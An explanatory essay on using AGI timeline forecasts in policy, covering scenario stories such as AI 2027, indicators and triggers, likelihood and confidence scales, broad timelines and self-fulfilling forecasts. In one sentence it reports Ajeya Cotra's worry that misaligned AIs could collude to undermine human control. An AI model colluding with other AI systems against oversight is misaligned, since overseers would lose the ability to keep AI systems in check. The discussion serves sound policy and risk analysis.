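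Detail can also make a scenario misleading. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of US-Soviet relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine. Each detail added to a story about AI can likewise make it more convincing, while lowering the chance that all of it happens.

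### What *AI 2027* is good for

*AI 2027* is the best-known detailed story about AGI. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that at each point in the story, he and his coauthors wrote what they thought was most likely to happen next. They based its pace on his median forecast when they started writing, which had moved later by publication. On AXRP, Eli Lifland defended its detail because it lets people examine specific hypotheses, although a vaguer account would be more likely to be true.

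A scenario built from many best guesses will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. Suppose a story has 20 turning points and follows the most likely option at each one, which has a 60% chance given everything before it. The whole story then has about a 1 in 27,000 chance of happening, even if no other story of the same length is more likely. Readers can therefore judge *AI 2027* better by asking which of its turning points would have to go differently for the ending to change, and how likely that is, than by asking whether the whole story will come true.

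A story this specific has advantages over a bare probability. A reader who disagrees with it can name the month in which they think it goes wrong. People can also compare it with events, as its authors did when they measured progress at about three-quarters of the story's pace. And writers who have to describe what a government does the week after a company automates its research may find they don't know who would tell the government.

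Kokotajlo recommends the same exercise, which he calls "scenario scrutiny", for testing plans. For example, supporters of a proposal that governments halt training once AI can do most AI research would write out, month by month, how the halt would happen. Someone has to measure the automation, a company has to report a result that will cost it money, and officials have to persuade a rival country to stop too. If the scenario works only because a sceptical leader changes their mind overnight, the plan has a weakness that its supporters may have missed when they wrote a summary of it.

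The story's success has also created problems. Toby Ord expects that when 2027 passes without its events happening, people will treat its authors, and perhaps everyone who worries about AI, as discredited. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that AI becomes so important in the story that "the history of the world becomes the history of AI". That simplifies the writing, but the real 2027 will also have elections, wars and financial trouble that might speed AI up or slow it down. A ministry that rehearsed only this scenario would be prepared for a short race between American and Chinese companies, but might be unprepared if AGI came in 2036 from a company that doesn't exist yet.

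### Turning a scenario into questions

Planners can avoid relying on a single scenario by writing several different ones and forecasting which is coming. Peter Scoblic, a specialist in strategic foresight, and Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous, proposed this in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020. For each scenario, planners identify near-term events that would be early signs of it and turn them into questions with clear resolution criteria. Forecasters answer the questions and update their answers as news arrives.

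A hypothetical planner has three broad scenarios for AI until 2030. The question is whether METR will find by the end of 2027 that Anthropic is progressing at no less than four times its old pace.

| | Progress stalls | Progress stays steady | Progress runs away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability now | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Chance of "yes" in this scenario | 1% | 10% | 60% |
| Probability after "yes" | 1% | 25% | 74% |
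| Probability after "no" | 31% | 56% | 13% |

The overall chance of "yes" is about 20%. If forecasters raised it to 50% in the summer of 2027, the planner would have reason to take the third scenario more seriously months before METR reported. A question about next year's score on a popular test might be easier to write, but it would be useless if all three scenarios made a high score equally likely.

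Sarma and colleagues recommend something similar, with triggers for reassessment. For example, planners who assume AGI is far off should reconsider if AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. They also match the timing of each policy to the evidence it depends on. Security measures should respond to what a model can do in tests, before a company releases it. Help for workers can respond to job losses and wages, if the government has built the necessary systems in advance. Support for domestic research and training should continue whatever the forecasts, because stopping and restarting it is expensive.

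The same review warns against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to last for years, and no single result changed policy much. This warning doesn't rule out using a result to trigger a meeting rather than a pause. Nobody can specify in advance every circumstance that would justify a pause, but an agency can commit to meeting within two weeks of a certain result and publishing what it decides, which makes the result harder to ignore.

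People could still disagree about whether even these triggers had been met. Some would say that AI's success at enormous but easily checked software tasks already meets the first one, and others would say that real projects are messier. The indicators also need frequent updating. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed FrontierMath as a test on which the best models were still well below expert level, but that assessment was out of date by September.

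They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the date of AGI would change under a different investment policy or treaty. The answers are more useful to an official than a single probability, but they can be misleading. Suppose that in 2028 AGI is equally likely to look near or far off, and that governments are much more willing to sign a treaty if it looks near.

| | AGI looks near | AGI looks far off |
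|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments sign a treaty | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2030 with the treaty | 40% | 5% |
| Chance of AGI by 2030 without it | 80% | 10% |

The treaty halves the chance of AGI in both columns. Yet the correct answer to "How likely is AGI by 2030 if governments sign?" is 36%, compared with only 23% if they don't, because signing is evidence that AGI was already near. An official who mistook this difference for the treaty's effect would conclude that treaties speed up AI. The organisers can prevent this mistake by asking how much difference a treaty would make given the same evidence about how near AGI is.

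### Separating likelihood from confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has advised governments on uncertain evidence for decades, uses one scale for how likely something is and another for how well the evidence supports the finding. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "about as likely as not" 33–66%. Confidence ratings run from "very low" to "very high" and depend on the quality and amount of evidence and on how much experts agree. The panel tells its authors not to treat confidence as a probability.

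With separate scales for likelihood and confidence, a forecaster can report that AGI by 2035 is about as likely as not, with low confidence. An official should then expect the estimate to change and should avoid hard-to-reverse decisions unless the probability threshold for acting is so low that almost any plausible revision would leave the decision unchanged.

AGI forecasts fit the climate panel's rules badly. The panel generally gives a likelihood only when it has high confidence in a finding. Few people could honestly claim high confidence about the date of AGI, so applying the rule strictly would remove almost all the probabilities. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues also found that readers took the panel's likelihood phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than it intended, and that printing the numerical range next to the phrase helped. An AI panel would do well to copy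 the climate panel's confidence and likelihood scales and always print the numbers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes several paths that AI could plausibly take by 2030. Progress could level off, continue at about its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. The report explains what could lead to each path and where evidence is missing. It doesn't average the paths into a single date, so minority views stay visible. But an official who would act only if the fast path were at least 10% likely needs to know whether its probability is nearer 2% or 30%, and a list of plausible paths doesn't provide that. A table with each group's rough probability beside its reasons would help such an official more.

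### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord (2026) argues in *Broad Timelines* that most people should not choose between short and long timelines. Well-informed experts disagree so much that anyone with a narrow range of dates must assume that almost everyone whose estimate falls outside it is wrong. Many of these experts also have wide ranges. In March 2026, Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance of this happening by then. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050.

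Ord divides that forecast by American presidential terms, which gives a 28% chance that this AI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% after that. The next term is the most likely, but a planner who prepared only for that one would have a 65% chance of being wrong. Ord's own forecast is for transformative AI, loosely defined as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. That forecast has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of three to 100 years.

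A wide range of possible dates for AGI doesn't entitle people to pick whichever one they like. Ord compares this to a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the nearby volcano will erupt next year. He thinks governments should do more to hedge against AGI arriving early. But people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and bet on an early date. He reminds them that the world could be very different in 2035. A financial bubble may have ruined today's leading companies, export controls may have pushed China into building a better chip industry of its own, and high unemployment may have changed what voters want. Plans that depend on who runs which company in 2026 would then be of little use.

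Slow projects look better on this view. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to be written, published and read widely enough to matter. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if there were no chance of AI arriving first. The same reasoning applies to founding a research field or training students.

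The argument is sound, but the 80% depends entirely on Ord's forecast. Someone who thinks AI will more likely than not transform the world before 2029 should expect a book begun now to keep less than half of its value. Kokotajlo's forecasts have become much earlier since March, so his range supports slow projects less than it did. Ord's advice to consider the whole range still holds, but people with different ranges will make different plans.

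A commenter on the essay would put most effort into early dates even if the forecast covers a broad range, because early arrival is more dangerous, fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, and it is easier to plan for a world like today's. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early and an 80% chance of arriving later, and a year of work aimed at the right dates does five times as much good if AI comes early. Work aimed at early dates is then worth 0.2 × 5 = 1 on average, and work aimed at later dates 0.8. The fivefold advantage is invented, and if it were threefold, work aimed at later dates would be worth more. People who agree about the timeline could still disagree about this ratio.

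### Waiting for better evidence

People who wait for the disagreement to narrow before acting may wait too long. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, expects several fundamental debates about AI to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course. He wants a pause now. He gives a p(doom) rather than a timeline, putting the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%. He uses the figure to convey that these debates are unresolved and doesn't claim it is precise. Unresolved debates are a weak reason for choosing 50% over 20% or 80%, but his argument against waiting doesn't depend on that number.

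Arvind Narayanan is more optimistic about warnings. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he agrees that he is assuming that, if he were wrong about the danger, a clear warning would come before it was too late. If none came, he thinks the most likely reason would be that people had not looked hard enough for one. In the same exchange, Ajeya Cotra worries that misaligned AIs could work together to undermine human control, so people could not rely on some AIs to keep others in check.

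The decision threshold can show how likely a timely warning must be to justify waiting. With the earlier values and p at 20%, preparing now gains 0.2 × 10 − 1, or 1 on average. The government could instead wait and prepare only if it sees a clear warning. If an explosion is coming, the warning arrives in time with probability w, and there are no false alarms. Waiting then gains 0.2 × w × (10 − 1), or 1.8w on average. So waiting is better only if w is above about 56%.

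That assumes late preparation works as well as early preparation. If late preparation prevents a quarter of the loss instead of half, waiting gains only 0.8w, and preparing now is better even if a warning is certain. But at 10%, preparing now only breaks even, so waiting is better if there is any chance of a useful warning. Irving's argument is therefore strongest for measures that take years to work, while Narayanan's is strongest for measures that a government could adopt within weeks.

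Governments can make an early warning more likely. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Cotra argues for much better early warning systems because benchmark results are not enough. She thinks public reporting by companies may be essential. Companies resist this for competitive reasons, to protect their intellectual property and to avoid bad publicity. METR's investigation at Anthropic gave outsiders one such warning, but only because the company gave METR access.

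Preparing for everything would also have drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues note that rules written too early can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back useful defensive tools and discourage research. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. And if a small chance of catastrophe is enough to justify a precaution, it justifies every precaution, including those that compete for the same money and staff.

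Katja Grace's *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) argues that many people in AI worry far too much about over-regulation. She calls its cost minuscule compared with that of under-regulation, and thinks a society that stopped developing AI would be unlikely to take an extremely long time to restart. If the potential loss is human extinction, she is right that C can be very large before preparing stops being worthwhile. But a large L doesn't by itself justify a measure with a tiny r. With C = 1 and L = 20, a rule that prevents only 2% of the loss has a threshold of 250%, so it would not be worthwhile even if the explosion were certain. A larger L lowers the threshold even for rules that look useless, but a more effective rule at the same cost would still prevent more of the loss.

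A planner with a limited budget can start with measures that would help under almost any AGI timeline, such as hiring people who can evaluate AI systems. The remaining money can go to whichever measure prevents the most expected loss per dollar, as long as someone reviews that choice when the evidence changes.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A published forecast of AGI can affect when AGI arrives. If it convinces investors that AGI is close, they may pay for more chips, and talented people may leave other fields to work on AGI. A government that believes a rival is about to build AGI may start a race. The same forecast could also frighten governments into slowing development, while a later date might lead them to relax.

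Forecasts can strongly influence what they predict, as happened with computer chips. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. Sarma and colleagues describe how the American semiconductor industry then used this trend as the baseline for its technology plans. Moore himself thought the trend had become more or less self-fulfilling, because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't match that pace. The shared expectation helped firms coordinate investment. An expected date for AGI could likewise help companies coordinate, including on safety research, but it could equally lead them all to rush.

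A warning can instead make itself wrong. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2030 is 60% if governments do nothing and 20% if they slow development. Suppose also that the chance of a slowdown equals the probability of AGI by 2030 that a respected forecaster publishes. If the forecaster publishes 60%, the true chance falls to 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20%, or 36%. Publishing 36% would reassure governments and raise the true chance to about 46%. Only a forecast of about 43% would still be correct after publication. This is the solution of f = 0.6 − 0.4f, where f is the published probability.

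Herbert Simon, who made the failed 1965 prediction about machines doing all human work, showed in 1954 that an election forecaster could in principle allow for the forecast's own effect on voters in this way. Nobody knows how strongly governments, investors and rival companies would react to an AGI forecast, so a forecaster can't calculate the adjustment. A published 43% would also be hard to explain to readers who want to know what happens if nobody acts.

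Publishing the 60% and the 20% separately avoids most of the difficulty, because a government's reaction changes which figure applies without making either one wrong. It also makes later scoring fairer. If the government slows development and AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, people should judge the forecaster on the 20%, because the 60% will remain untested.
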